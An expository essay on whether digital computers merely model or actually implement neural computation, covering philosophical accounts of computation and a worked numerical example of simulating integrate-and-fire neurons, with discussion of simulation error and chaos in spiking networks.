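# Computational Modelling and Computational Implementation of Neural Processes on Digital Hardware

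## What is the difference between modelling a process and computing it?

A computational model of a neural process is a computer program that calculates, step by step, what a group of neurons will do. Neuroscientists write such programs to predict and explain the activity of nervous tissue, and usually run them on ordinary digital computers. Many also think the tissue itself computes, in the sense that a circuit of neurons takes in signals, transforms them according to some rule and passes on the result. If so, there are two computations, one in the brain and one in the machine, and philosophers disagree about how they are related. The machine may carry out the neurons' computation in different hardware, or it may carry out a different computation whose results an investigator can read as a description of the neurons.

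Some simulations only describe a process, while others also carry it out. A laptop running a storm forecast stores numbers for pressure, temperature and wind speed and updates them using equations from physics, but no wind blows inside it, however good the forecast. A laptop imitating a pocket calculator does perform addition: when the user enters 7 + 5, it computes 12. People who deny that a simulated brain could be conscious usually cite cases like the storm. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) lists several, including a simulated furnace that heats no room and a simulated stomach that digests no food. Such cases can't settle on their own whether a simulated brain could be conscious, because some simulations, like the calculator, are also instances of the process they imitate.

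A program can add numbers but can only model a storm. A storm needs moving air and water, while an addition needs only a system that reliably goes from two numerals to the numeral for their sum, whether that system is made of gears or transistors. Neural computation, if it exists, resembles addition in being a computation, but it also resembles a storm in being a natural process in a particular material with its own timing and chemistry.

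### Modelling and explaining

*Computational Modelling vs. Computational Explanation* (Piccinini, 2007) clarifies this distinction. In computational modelling, a scientist uses a computation to describe a system. In computational explanation, a scientist explains what a system does by the computation that the system itself performs. A weather forecaster is modelling, because the only computation takes place in the forecaster's computer. Saying that a calculator shows 12 because it added 7 and 5 is a computational explanation, because the calculator itself performed the addition.

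A model's success does not make it an explanation of this second kind. A program can predict the path of Mars, for example, by storing the planet's position and velocity, calculating the Sun's pull at that distance, updating the velocity and then the position over a short interval, and repeating these steps. Its predictions may be very accurate, but the orbit is explained by the Sun's pull bending the planet's path, without our supposing that Mars stores numbers or applies a rule to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* makes the same point about rocks, rivers and ecosystems, all of which scientists can model on a computer.

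Any moderately complex system, such as a galaxy or a brain, fits many computational models. Modellers can divide the system into large or small cells, and choose different time steps and different rules for updating the cells. If a model's success were enough to show that the system performs the model's computation, the system would have to perform all of these computations at once. That would be a strange conclusion about a galaxy, and it would not help identify which computation a brain performs.

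Some philosophers hold that planets compute. *Limited pancomputationalism* is the view that every physical system performs at least some computation, and *Does the solar system compute the laws of motion?* recommends accepting this consequence rather than complicating the account of computation that leads to it. On that account, a system computes because of how its states depend on one another, including how they would have changed had things been different. The existence of a good program for predicting planets is irrelevant to this, so even a philosopher who says that the solar system computes can agree that modelling it doesn't show that it does.

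A digital computer's ability to reproduce the brain's behaviour does not show that the brain is a computer. If it did, Mars would be a computer too, because a digital computer can also reproduce its behaviour. The Church–Turing thesis does not close this gap. It holds that a Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape under a finite set of rules, can compute any function that a person can work out by following an algorithm. Digital computers are practical counterparts of such machines. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examined the most prominent arguments from the thesis to a computational theory of mind and judged them unsound. He treats the theory as an empirical hypothesis, which needs evidence about minds and brains.

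Piccinini and Shagrir give different accounts of computation, but on both, evidence that the brain computes has to come from the brain's own workings. Piccinini's account is mechanistic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a computing system is a mechanism whose organised components have functions, and one of the system's functions is to process certain variables according to a rule. Mars doesn't meet this definition because its parts have no functions. A stomach has functions, but processing variables in the required sense is not one of them. The brain comes closer, because its parts plainly have functions and passing signals seems to be one of them. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) instead holds that a computing system must have states that represent something, and that the relations among those states must mirror relations in what they represent.

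The fact that our computational models of the brain are so simplified does not show that the brain does not compute. Sprevak, in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, points out that we simplify calculators too. The addition function covers every pair of numbers, while a real calculator handles only those that fit its display. Strictly speaking, it does not compute the whole addition function, yet if anything literally computes, a calculator does. Mazviita Chirimuuta, whose book *The Brain Abstracted* Sprevak was discussing, accepts the point about simplification but argues that brains differ from calculators in another way. Engineers build a calculator so that its causal structure will match the formalism closely enough to be useful. No engineer did this for the brain, and in living things structure and function tend to depend heavily on each other. She objects to comparing brains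 with digital computers, but allows that they may be more like analog ones. The exchange seems to leave open whether the brain computes, as one should expect if the question is empirical.

### The basic terms

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using the word "simulation" for several relations at once. The example of a pocket calculator is enough to distinguish most of them.

A process is a *simulation* of a target when an interpreter can map the process's states onto the states of a model of that target. The storm program is a simulation because a meteorologist reads certain memory contents as pressures and others as wind speeds. Kanai and Ma call this external simulation and stress that it depends partly on the observer's conventions.

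*Implementation* is more demanding than modelling. A physical system implements a computation when its own states and transitions carry out that computation. Suppose that f assigns a computational state to each relevant physical state. If an input takes the system from physical state p to physical state p′, the corresponding input must take the computation from f(p) to f(p′). This must hold for every input covered by the computation's rules, including those that nobody ever supplied. A calculator implements addition, within the limits of its display, because it would also have given the right answer to sums the user never tried.

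A system implements a computation only if the mapping between them would also hold for other inputs. A NOT gate is a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so a gate that receives its own output as its next input will alternate between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a rock that warms one degree at a time in the morning sun to show how easily a mapping can be made. If the first and third temperatures are labelled 0 and the second and fourth 1, the rock has apparently gone through the gate's sequence, 0101. But if the rock were at the first temperature in the evening, it might well cool. The labels fit what the rock did that morning but give no reason to expect anything about what it would do in other conditions, so the rock does not implement the gate.

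*Emulation* is simulation in enough detail to reproduce a system's internal states and transitions as well as its outputs. One program might do sums by whatever method its author found convenient. Another might follow the calculator's chip register by register, so that a technician could stop it anywhere and see what the chip would contain at that point. Only the second emulates the calculator. (Usage varies: an Open University course reserves the word for a copy in the same kind of physical substance as the original, which is closer to duplication.)

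*Duplication* means building a second system with the properties and causal processes that matter in the first. A factory duplicates a calculator when it makes another with the same circuits.

A machine can have several of these relations to another system at once. A laptop that emulates the calculator also simulates it and implements addition, though it does not duplicate the calculator's chip. Kanai and Ma think that people who dismiss simulated brains often start from the true claim that a computer does not duplicate a brain and conclude that it lacks the organisation that matters. That conclusion may be true, but it needs a separate argument.

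A computational *vehicle* is the physical variable that a computing system manipulates. The vehicles are voltage levels in an electronic calculator and may be wheel rotations in a mechanical one. In a nervous system, the usual candidate is the *spike train*, the sequence of brief voltage pulses that a neuron sends to others. A process is *medium independent* if we can define it without mentioning a particular physical medium and several media can carry it out. Addition is medium independent, but digestion is not, because breaking down food requires the right chemistry. The medium must still have enough ways of varying, and a mechanism must be able to organise and control them. Researchers dispute whether, and to what degree, neural processes are medium independent.

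### Generic, digital and analog computation

Most philosophers of computation have a broader claim in mind than people who say that the brain computes and mean only that it resembles a laptop. Colombo and Piccinini, in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, use *generic computation* as an umbrella term. On the mechanistic account, it is the processing of medium-independent vehicles according to rules that depend on differences between portions of the vehicles. This definition does not mention zeros and ones, stored programs or a central processor.

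*Digital computation* operates on strings of digits. A digit here is a token of one of finitely many types that the system can distinguish unambiguously, and its position in the string matters, so 12 differs from 21. Colombo and Piccinini give the example of a Turing machine with three rules: replace each 0 with a 1, replace each 1 with a 0, and halt at the first blank. It turns 011 into 100. Ordinary computers are far more efficient, but they also perform discrete operations on strings of discrete symbols.

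*Analog computation* is usually defined as computation on variables that can vary continuously, using operations such as integration. The standard historical example is the differential analyser, a machine for solving differential equations in which the turning of a shaft could represent a changing quantity. The philosopher Corey Maley has defended a rival definition, on which an analog computer represents quantities by the size of its own magnitudes, so that a larger quantity in the world corresponds to a larger one in the machine. The shaft is analog on both definitions, but a device that represents by size and moves in steps is analog only on Maley's.

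A computation need not be either digital or analog. Quantum computers, for instance, process states that are not strings of digits. *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013) argues that typical neural signals are neither continuous signals nor strings of digits, and concludes that neural computation is a kind of its own (*sui generis*).

### The question

Suppose neurons compute in a way that is neither digital nor analog, and a digital computer runs an accurate model of them. Does the computer perform the same computation as the neurons, a different computation that describes theirs, or both?

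Unlike the rock, the machine computes something. It processes strings of digits under rules, as engineers designed it to do, and it would still do so if the program calculated tax returns. However, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that all computation is computation for an observer, who has to supply the mapping. On this view, whether the machine computes, and what it computes, depend on someone's interpretation. Those who take computation to be an objective feature of some physical systems can agree that the computer running the brain model computes, but they disagree about which computation, or computations, it performs.

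A computer that runs a neural model might both model the neurons' computation and perform it, by means of operations on digits. Programmers already talk about compiled programs in a similar way. Sprevak describes how a compiler may reorder a program's steps, unroll its loops and replace inferences with look-up tables, until the result is close to unreadable. Engineers still say that the machine runs the programmer's algorithm, and they mean it literally. In the compiler's case, however, the computation is digital at both levels. If neural computation is a third kind, the machine would have to perform a non-digital computation by way of a digital one, and it is unclear whether this makes sense.

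This question is easily confused with two others. The first is whether the brain computes at all. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) argues that evidence could refute the claim that it does, by showing that the brain uses no representations or that the mechanisms that manipulate them respond to anything other than the properties that do the representing. If the brain does not compute, a digital machine can still model it, as the program models Mars, but there is no neural computation for the machine to perform.

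The second question is whether performing the right computation is enough for having a mind. The most influential objection is John Searle's, that simulating a mind does not produce one, just as simulating a storm does not make anything wet. *The Myth of Mind Uploading* (2021) separates the assumption that we could build a realistic simulation of a human brain from the assumption that the simulation would have a conscious mind, and rejects both as implausible. If minds also need a living body or a particular chemistry, a machine might perform exactly the computation that neurons perform and still lack a mind. It is also possible that a machine could have some sort of mind while computing in a way that no brain does. Kanai and Ma therefore state their main result as a conditional: if consciousness depends only on a certain intrinsic causal and computational organisation, then any system with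 that organisation, simulated or otherwise, has the same conscious properties.

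## Why might neurons compute in a way that digital computers do not?

A neuron receives signals from other neurons across small gaps called synapses. Some signals raise its voltage and others lower it. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a spike down its output fibre. The spike releases chemicals at the synapses there, and these raise or lower the voltage of the next neurons. A stronger stimulus does not produce a bigger spike, just as more smoke does not make a smoke detector's alarm louder (Maley, 2018, *Toward Analog Neural Computation*). Physiologists call this the all-or-none law, and it is the main reason people have likened neurons to the two-state circuits of a digital computer.

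Gualtiero Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argue in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* that the likeness is misleading. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Neural processes are computations in the generic sense.
2. Digital computation requires strings of digits.
3. Analog computation requires continuous signals.
4. Typical neural signals, such as spike trains, are graded like continuous signals but consist of discrete spikes, so they are neither continuous signals nor strings of digits.
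5. So neural computation is neither digital nor analog. It is a kind of its own.

The argument concerns how neurons compute. Nothing in it implies that they can reach results that a laptop can't.

The first premise requires that neurons process medium-independent vehicles under a rule, where a rule is only a map from inputs to outputs and need not be stored anywhere. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* gives the example of the noctuid moth, which bats hunt by echolocation. The moth's ear produces spikes at a frequency that rises with the loudness of the sound. When the spike frequency is low, the moth steers away from the source, and when it is high, the moth flies erratically or folds its wings. Its behaviour depends on how often the spikes come. The chemistry matters only because it maintains that frequency, and electrical pulses in a wire could have the same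 frequency.

### What a string of digits requires

A signal with two states is digital only if its parts also fall reliably into types and come in an order. Colombo and Piccinini add that a digital system performs its operations in intervals of precisely defined duration.

An electronic computer meets these conditions because engineers designed it to. In binary, the number 86 is 01010110, and a circuit might hold it as eight voltages, with five volts for each 1 and zero for each 0. One of the voltages may be 4.8 instead of five, but the circuit responds to both in the same way. A clock divides time into intervals, and a pulse that comes slightly early or late within its interval still counts as the same digit.

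The timing of spikes in a spike train often matters. Neuroscientists call it rate coding when the number of spikes in a period affects what happens downstream, as in the moth, and temporal coding when the precise timing of the spikes matters. For example, animals can locate a sound using small timing differences between signals from different parts of the auditory system.

A neuron's spikes can be recorded as binary digits by dividing time into slots, but the physiologist chooses the slot length, and nothing in the neuron determines which length is right. Suppose that a neuron fires at 2.6, 5.6 and 11.6 milliseconds. If the slots are four milliseconds long, each contains one spike, so the record reads 111. If the second spike had come at 7.6 milliseconds, the record would be the same, although the gap between the first two spikes would have grown from three milliseconds to five. A neuron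 sensitive to that gap would respond differently. Slots of one millisecond would catch the change, but the record would then have twelve digits, nine of them zeros. With slots of half a millisecond, it would have twenty-four digits, twenty-one of them zeros.

A spike train is not itself a string of ones and zeros, because the next neuron responds to the time elapsed between spikes rather than to a count of zeros. A digital record that divides time into slots and marks each one 1 or 0 can still be good enough for any practical purpose. This may well be because neural timing is noisy, so slots below a certain width lose nothing that matters.

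The premise is about typical signals, and there may be exceptions. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, Piccinini allows that some neural computations may be digital or approximately so, which he calls an interesting empirical question. In *Rate vs. timing (XVII) Analog vs. digital*, Brette mentions proposals in which a pattern of spikes stands for a symbol. If neurons could reliably sort such patterns into a finite number of types and process them in order, the patterns might serve as digits even though single spikes don't. But Brette also points out that other spike-based theories work differently. In Sophie Denève's theory, for example, neurons use spikes to reconstruct analog signals.

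### The digital neuron of 1943

The best-known model in which spikes do act as digits is much older. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) describes networks of simplified neurons in logical notation. Time advances in steps of one synaptic delay, the interval of a little over half a millisecond between impulses arriving at a neuron and the neuron firing its own. At each step a neuron either fires or stays silent, and N₂(t) means that neuron 2 fires at step t.

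One of their examples is an illusion. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, it can feel warm, while a longer touch feels cold. Let neuron 1 be a heat receptor and neuron 2 a cold receptor, and let the firing of neurons 3 and 4 go with feeling heat and feeling cold. The network then follows two rules:

N₃(t) if and only if N₁(t−1), or N₂(t−3) and not N₂(t−2)

N₄(t) if and only if N₂(t−2) and N₂(t−1)

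If the cold receptor fires for one step and then stops, its activity is 10, and the heat neuron fires two steps after the silence. If the receptor fires for two steps in a row, its activity is 11, and the cold neuron fires at the next step. Activity in a network like this does consist of strings of digits, because there are two types of token, a spike (1) and a silence (0), and their order matters, since 10 triggers the heat neuron and 01 does not.

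McCulloch and Pitts needed five assumptions to get this result: (1) neurons are all-or-none; (2) a fixed number of synapses must be active at nearly the same time to make a neuron fire, whatever it has done before; (3) the only significant delay is at the synapse; (4) a single active inhibitory synapse prevents firing; and (5) the connections never change.

Physiologists still accept the first assumption as a good approximation for most spikes, but the others are false as general claims about neurons. A neuron's threshold changes after it fires, inhibition may make firing harder without preventing it, and learning alters the connections. McCulloch and Pitts knew most of this. They argued that a network with changing thresholds or weaker inhibition could be replaced by one that obeyed the assumptions and gave the same results, but warned that this formal equivalence was not a factual explanation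 of what neurons do.

The assumption about delays matters most here. *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* (Piccinini, 2004) explains that it put all the neurons in step, so that everything in the network happened within intervals of equal length and affected only the next interval. Biophysicists in Nicolas Rashevsky's group, to which Pitts belonged, were then using differential and integral equations to describe the frequency of impulses. Dividing time into equal steps let McCulloch and Pitts use logic instead. Real neurons, however, have no common clock. The equivalence proofs establish that two networks do the same thing apart from differences in time. McCulloch and Pitts said that these proofs were sufficient only where the exact time taken was not crucial, so they are not sufficient if neurons compute with the timing and frequency of their spikes.

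Pitts did not think that neurons had to be either digital or analog. In *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, Piccinini quotes him as telling a 1950 cybernetics conference that there was "a third between the two", since people had defined digital and analog devices independently and they were not logical opposites. The participants used the words to draw at least three distinctions: between discrete and continuous variables, between digital computers and differential analysers, and between coding information by numerals and coding it by a quantity that varies with what it represents. A spike is digital in the first sense, while a firing rate may be analog in the third.

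### Is neural computation analog after all?

When Piccinini and Bahar deny that neural computation is analog, they have in mind machines like the differential analyser, whose shafts have a position at every instant. A firing rate is the number of spikes over a period, so a spike train has no firing rate at an instant.

Maley (2018), in *Analog Computation in Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, replies that analog representation means representing one quantity by the size of another, which need not vary continuously. A digital machine represents 345 by the digits 3, 4 and 5 in order, while an analog one may represent it by 345 volts. Maley observes that a watch whose hands move in ticks is still an analog watch, and that engineers built relays into analog computers so that a voltage could jump from one level to another. On this account the moth's firing rate is a clear case of analog representation,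 even though spikes are discrete, because the rate rises as the sound gets louder.

He also cites evidence that spikes are less uniform than the all-or-none law implies. In some neurons, a wider spike has a larger effect on the next cell, and a higher voltage before the spike makes it more likely to release some chemical at the synapse. This variation makes it even harder to treat spikes as digits, but it also weakens the other half of Piccinini and Bahar's argument, which relies on a contrast between discrete spikes and continuous signals. Piccinini's later wording, that neural signals consist primarily of mostly all-or-none spikes, allows for some variation of this kind.

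Piccinini says that he agrees with Maley's main conclusion, given how Maley defines analog computation, so their disagreement is smaller than it looks. Maley also complains that the broad notion of generic computation seems ad hoc because it adds only neural and mental computation to the familiar cases. That seems wrong, since Colombo and Piccinini also use the notion to cover quantum, molecular and other unconventional kinds of computing. A better objection targets the step from "neither digital nor analog" to "a kind of its own". Rate codes and timing codes might turn out to be two kinds, or some neural systems might be hybrids of digital and analog. The argument excludes two classifications, but more work is needed to show that everything left over belongs to a single kind.

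Maley and Piccinini do disagree about representation. Maley thinks that nothing computes without representing something, while Piccinini thinks that neurons typically represent but that computation can occur without representation. On either view, typical neural computation is not digital, so a digital computer running a model of neurons uses a different kind of vehicle than the neurons do. Calling the neurons analog would only make this case comparable to the digital emulation of analog machines.

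Maria Serban's *The scope and limits of a mechanistic view of computational explanation* (2015) questions the idea that computational explanations in neuroscience are a species of mechanistic explanation. A mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts and shows how their activities produce what the system does. Serban draws on work on small circuits and whole systems to argue that some computational explanations are partly independent of such details. For instance, cells early in the visual pathway may respond to edges partly because picking out edges is an efficient way of summarising a natural scene. That reason would apply equally to a camera's software, and it doesn't involve spikes. Explanations of this sort suggest that the kind of vehicle may be irrelevant to some of what we want to know about the brain's computations, though they don't make spikes digital.

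### From "not digital" to "only simulated"

Even if neural computation is not digital, it does not follow that a digital computer can only simulate it. A mechanical calculator adds without using electronics, yet an electronic calculator can perform the same additions rather than only simulate them, because addition is medium independent.

Anyone who argues that neurons compute in a way that digital computers do not has to explain why the difference between spike trains and digits is unlike the difference between gears and transistors, which can carry out the same computation. They need the premise that a computation is defined partly by the kind of vehicle it manipulates. If so, manipulating strings of digits can't be the same computation as manipulating spike trains, however well the results agree. They also have to claim that digits are the computer's only vehicles, since a programmer might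 think that the simulated spikes, which the machine makes out of digits, are vehicles too.

The premise about vehicles is not obviously true. A person can multiply 2 by 3 on a slide rule, by moving one length along another, or on paper, by writing numerals. Both methods give 6. They perform the same computation if only the function from inputs to outputs matters, but different computations if the vehicles matter too. Philosophers disagree about which view is right, and the sui generis thesis does not settle the question.

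Maley comes close to asserting the premise in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, where he says that types of computation differ because they use different types of representation. We can accept this as a way of sorting computations and still ask whether two computations of different types might be the same in the respect that matters to a theory of mind. He adds that digital computers can approximate analog computations, and that the fact that they approximate shows that they perform them in a fundamentally different way. This argument seems weaker, because a calculator that gives 0.333 for one divided by three is still dividing, even though its answer is approximate.

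Piccinini and Bahar conclude that neural computation needs its own mathematics, and that theories of cognition which rely on other notions of computation should be replaced or reinterpreted. That is reasonable advice for someone who wants to know how brains work, and it would still be reasonable if digital computers could perform the same computations by other means.

Piccinini holds that the frequency and timing of neural signals are multiply realizable, meaning that different physical systems can have them. A circuit that sent pulses with the same relative timing as a neuron's spikes would therefore have the right kind of signals for neural computation, whatever it was made of. But a laptop can store the time of a spike as a numeral, and the numeral for 5.6 milliseconds need not appear in its memory three milliseconds after the numeral for 2.6. Neural computation may be medium-independent,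 and so possible outside neurons, even if a machine that stores spike times as numerals does not perform it.

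## What does a digital computer do when it runs a model of spiking neurons?

A program that models spiking neurons stores a few numbers for each neuron and updates them repeatedly by a fixed rule. For large networks, the rule often comes from the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which describes a neuron by little more than its voltage. Charge leaking through the cell's membrane pulls the voltage back towards a resting level. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires and its voltage drops to a reset level. More detailed models, such as Hodgkin and Huxley's of 1952, also describe the currents that produce the spike, which the integrate-and-fire model replaces with the reset rule.

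### One neuron, one millisecond at a time

Suppose that a neuron's resting and reset voltages are both −70 millivolts (mV) and its threshold is −50 mV. Its time constant, which sets how quickly charge leaks away, is 20 milliseconds. A steady input drives it with 25 mV, meaning that the voltage would settle 25 mV above rest, at −45 mV, if the neuron never fired. The voltage V then obeys the equation

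20 × dV/dt = −(V + 70) + 25

The right-hand side is the gap between V and −45 mV, so the voltage climbs quickly at first and more slowly as the gap shrinks. The gap starts at 25 mV and is 25e^(−t/20) mV after t milliseconds. The neuron fires when the gap reaches 5 mV, after 20 ln 5 ≈ 32.19 milliseconds.

A program can get close to this answer without solving the equation. The simplest method, forward Euler, moves time on in short steps and treats the voltage's rate of change as constant within each step. With steps of 1 millisecond, the program divides the current gap by 20 and adds the result to the voltage:

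−70 + 25/20 = −68.75 mV

−68.75 + 23.75/20 = −67.56 mV

After 31 steps the voltage is −50.10 mV, and after 32 it is −49.84 mV, which is above the threshold. The program records a spike at 32 milliseconds and sets the voltage back to −70 mV.

The result depends on the size of the step:

| Step | Spike time with forward Euler | Spike time with the exact voltage, checked once per step |
|---|---|---|
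| 5 ms | 30 ms | 35 ms |
| 1 ms | 32 ms | 33 ms |
| 0.1 ms | 32.2 ms | 32.2 ms |

Forward Euler makes two errors here. The voltage rises more slowly as each step goes on, but the program uses the rate from the start of the step throughout, so the stored voltage is too high. The program also checks the threshold only at the end of each step, which makes spikes late. With steps of 1 millisecond, these errors partly cancel, so forward Euler comes closer to the right answer than the exact method does. Both methods converge on the right answer as the steps get shorter.

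Physically, each step changes some bits in memory. In a common 32-bit format, the computer stores −70 as one bit for the sign, eight bits for a power of two and 23 bits for a fraction. To carry out the first step, the processor copies these bits from memory, passes them through circuits that subtract, divide and add, and writes the result, −68.75, in their place. The fraction begins 00011000 for −70 and 00010011 for −68.75, and all the other bits are the same, so the step changes three bits. In the neuron that the equation describes, the voltage across the membrane rises by about 1.22 mV in that millisecond, but nothing in the computer has to rise by that amount.

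### Sending spikes through a network

In the program, a spike is a set of scheduled changes to other neurons' voltages rather than a pulse. When neuron 7 crosses its threshold, the program looks up that neuron's list of connections, which gives the number of each target neuron, the strength of the synapse and the delay before the signal arrives. If one entry lists neuron 12, a strength of 0.5 mV and a delay of 3 ms, the program must add 0.5 mV to neuron 12's voltage three time steps later.

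*Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations* (Morrison, Straube and colleagues, 2007) describes a buffer for this purpose that works like a loop of tape. Each segment of the tape stores one number for one future step. The program adds 0.5 mV to the number three segments ahead, and when neuron 12 reaches that step, it receives the segment's total. If neuron 30 has also sent it 0.3 mV for the same step, the total is 0.8 mV, and the segment does not record how much came from each neuron. That information makes no difference in models where the effects of spikes simply add up.

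One processor can simulate many neurons by updating them in turn. It advances neuron 1 by a millisecond, then neuron 2, and so on to the last, before starting on the next millisecond. If spikes arrived instantly, neurons that the processor had already updated would receive a spike one step later than the others. Morrison and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring every spike to take at least one step to arrive, so every neuron gets its input in time, whatever the order of updating.

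Even in large simulations that use many processors, neurons have to share them. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network Simulation Software NEST* (van Albada, Rowley and colleagues, 2018) describes simulations of a model of the 77,169 neurons under a square millimetre of cortex. When NEST, a widely used simulator, ran the model at its most energy-efficient setting, about 144 parallel threads shared the neurons, so each thread handled more than 500. Whether such time-sharing destroys the network's causal structure is a separate question.

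These methods are *clock-driven*, because the program updates every neuron at every tick of a simulated clock. In *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, Brette, Rudolph and colleagues contrast them with *event-driven* methods, which jump from one spike to the next. An event-driven program would calculate at the start that the neuron in the example will fire at 32.19 milliseconds, and would not update it before then unless a signal arrived. If another neuron's spike arrived at 10 milliseconds and added 1 mV, the program would calculate the voltage at that moment (−60.16 mV), raise it to −59.16 mV and change the predicted firing time to 30.82 milliseconds. The program keeps a list of these predictions sorted by time and processes the earliest event first.

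The event-driven method needs a formula for the voltage at any moment and usually another for the time of the next spike. Simple integrate-and-fire models have such formulas, but the Hodgkin–Huxley model doesn't. The method also saves less work in a densely connected network. A cortical neuron may have 10,000 synapses, and if each delivers one spike per second, a spike arrives every tenth of a millisecond on average. Morrison and colleagues point out that the program then has to update the neuron about as often as a clock-driven program would.

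*Exact integration* still advances in fixed ticks, but it uses the equation's solution to calculate the voltage at each one. In the example, it multiplies the gap by e^(−1/20), or 0.9512, every millisecond, while forward Euler multiplies it by 0.95. The voltage between spikes is then exact, but the program still detects spikes only at the ticks. Morrison and colleagues therefore combine exact integration with interpolation. The exact voltage is −50.047 mV at 32 milliseconds and −49.801 mV at 33, and a straight line between these points crosses the threshold at 32.193 milliseconds, within 0.004 milliseconds of the correct spike time.

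### What the program shares with the neurons

Irvine's *Simulation in computational neuroscience* discusses a test from the philosophy of science for whether a model explains a mechanism. The test, due to David Kaplan, requires that the variables in the model correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and that the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's parts. It is a useful guide to what the model and the mechanism have in common.

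The example program does fairly well on this test. It stores a number for the membrane's voltage and, in a network, numbers for the strengths of synapses. These numbers depend on one another in the right way. If the programmer raises the simulated input current, the stored voltage reaches the threshold sooner, as a real neuron's would. If the programmer deletes a connection, the target neuron stops responding to that sender. The program therefore shares state variables and dependencies with the neuron, at least as the model describes it, and the dependencies hold even for inputs that nobody has tried.

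A clock-driven program also preserves the order of events, but only down to the length of a step. Brette and colleagues describe a case where three signals reach a neuron within one step and the first two are enough to make it fire. A common learning rule strengthens a synapse if its signal arrives before the neuron fires and weakens it if the signal arrives afterwards. A program that tracks exact times therefore strengthens the first two synapses and weakens the third, while a clock-driven program that moves all three signals to the end of the step strengthens all three.

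The computer lacks other features of the neuron. It has no membrane at −68.75 mV, and no pulse travels from neuron 7 to neuron 12. It represents the delay between these neurons as an offset in a buffer, and it updates neurons one after another, whereas biological neurons operate simultaneously.

The program also does not have to run in real time, since it stores spike times as numerals. In the 2018 comparison, NEST took about three seconds, at its fastest, to simulate one second of the cortical model. SpiNNaker, a machine designed for neural simulation, took about twenty seconds to reach similar accuracy. Newer hardware is faster. A gap between simulated time and real time does not prevent the program from solving the equations, though it may prevent it from performing the neurons' computation.

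### How large are the errors?

A simulation can be wrong because its equations misdescribe the neurons or because the program solves those equations inaccurately. NEST's *Questions and answers about precise neurons* makes this distinction in reply to the question of why precision matters when brains are noisy. If noise matters, it belongs in the model, where the scientist can control it, and the program should still solve that model accurately. A program with no numerical error might still describe the brain poorly if its equations are wrong.

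For a single neuron, numerical error can be tiny. Morrison and colleagues fed a model neuron 16,000 random input spikes per second and compared its voltage and spike times with those from a very fine reference simulation. Halving the time step roughly halved the error when spikes were confined to the ticks. With their best interpolation method, each halving cut the error by a factor of about sixteen, until the voltage error reached about 10⁻¹⁴ mV, the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

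Cruder methods can be much less accurate. Plesser (2024), in *Accelerating spiking neural network simulations with PymoNNto and PymoNNtorch*, investigated why NEST produced fewer spikes than several other simulators running supposedly the same model. With the neurons unconnected, exact integration gave 9.9 spikes per second and forward Euler gave 10.9. He concluded that forward Euler "actually changes the model under study".

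In the worked example, multiplying the gap by 0.95 every millisecond approximates a neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, but it exactly describes one with a time constant of about 19.5 milliseconds. Nobody could tell from the stored voltages which neuron the programmer meant. What the program simulates therefore depends partly on how someone interprets it. The rule it carries out, multiplying by 0.95 and resetting at the threshold, does not depend on interpretation in the same way.

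A program can also miss a spike if the voltage crosses the threshold and falls back between two checks. NEST's developers estimate that one of their methods misses up to five spikes per second, or one in 20,000, in a network of about 10,000 neurons that each fire around 10 times per second.

Errors of this size hardly affect average firing rates, but they can affect measures that depend on timing. Brette and colleagues simulated a network of 225 neurons with several step sizes and with an event-driven method. Depending on the method, the simulation delayed or missed moments when most of the neurons fired together, or produced spurious ones. When they added learning that depends on spike timing to a model of a single neuron, the same synapse could grow stronger under one method and weaker under another. A more recent mathematical analysis, *Numerical analysis for leaky-integrate-fire networks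 under Euler-Maruyama* (2026), also concludes that a step short enough to give accurate firing rates may still distort synchrony and timing-based learning.

### What one spike can do

In many networks, small errors grow. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In a standard 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Morrison and colleagues report that a difference like this is enough to give one of their networks a completely different pattern of spikes after a short time. NEST's developers say the same about running a network on machines with different number formats.

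Izhikevich (2009), in *Large scale model of the human brain*, tested the effect of a single spike in a model with a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses. He switched off all noise and perturbed one spike out of millions. Within half a second, the network's firing had completely reorganised.

In *Reservoirs of Stability*, Monteforte and Wolf (2011) simulated networks of inhibitory neurons and suppressed one spike. The neurons that would have received it were slightly less inhibited, so the network fired about one extra spike to replace it, and the average firing rate hardly changed. But the difference between the states of the disturbed and undisturbed networks grew exponentially, at a rate of roughly 0.9 times the number of inputs per neuron times the firing rate. With 1,000 inputs per neuron and 10 spikes per second, the difference doubles about every 0.08 milliseconds until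 the two states have nothing in common.

Much smaller disturbances died away in the same networks. Monteforte and Wolf describe the network's possible histories as lying in narrow tubes. A disturbance dies away if it is too small to push the network out of its tube, while a larger one moves the network into a neighbouring tube, where its activity follows a different course. *Statistical mechanics of phase-space partitioning in large-scale spiking neuron circuits* (2017) traces the boundary between tubes to particular pairs of spikes. As the disturbance grows, spike times shift smoothly until the two spikes in one of these pairs collide, and then the spike times change abruptly.

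So rounding errors need not always dominate the result, but relying on this would be risky because the tubes become narrower as networks grow. According to *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (2024), they also become narrower as the onset of the model's spikes becomes less sharp, and they vanish at a critical value of that sharpness.

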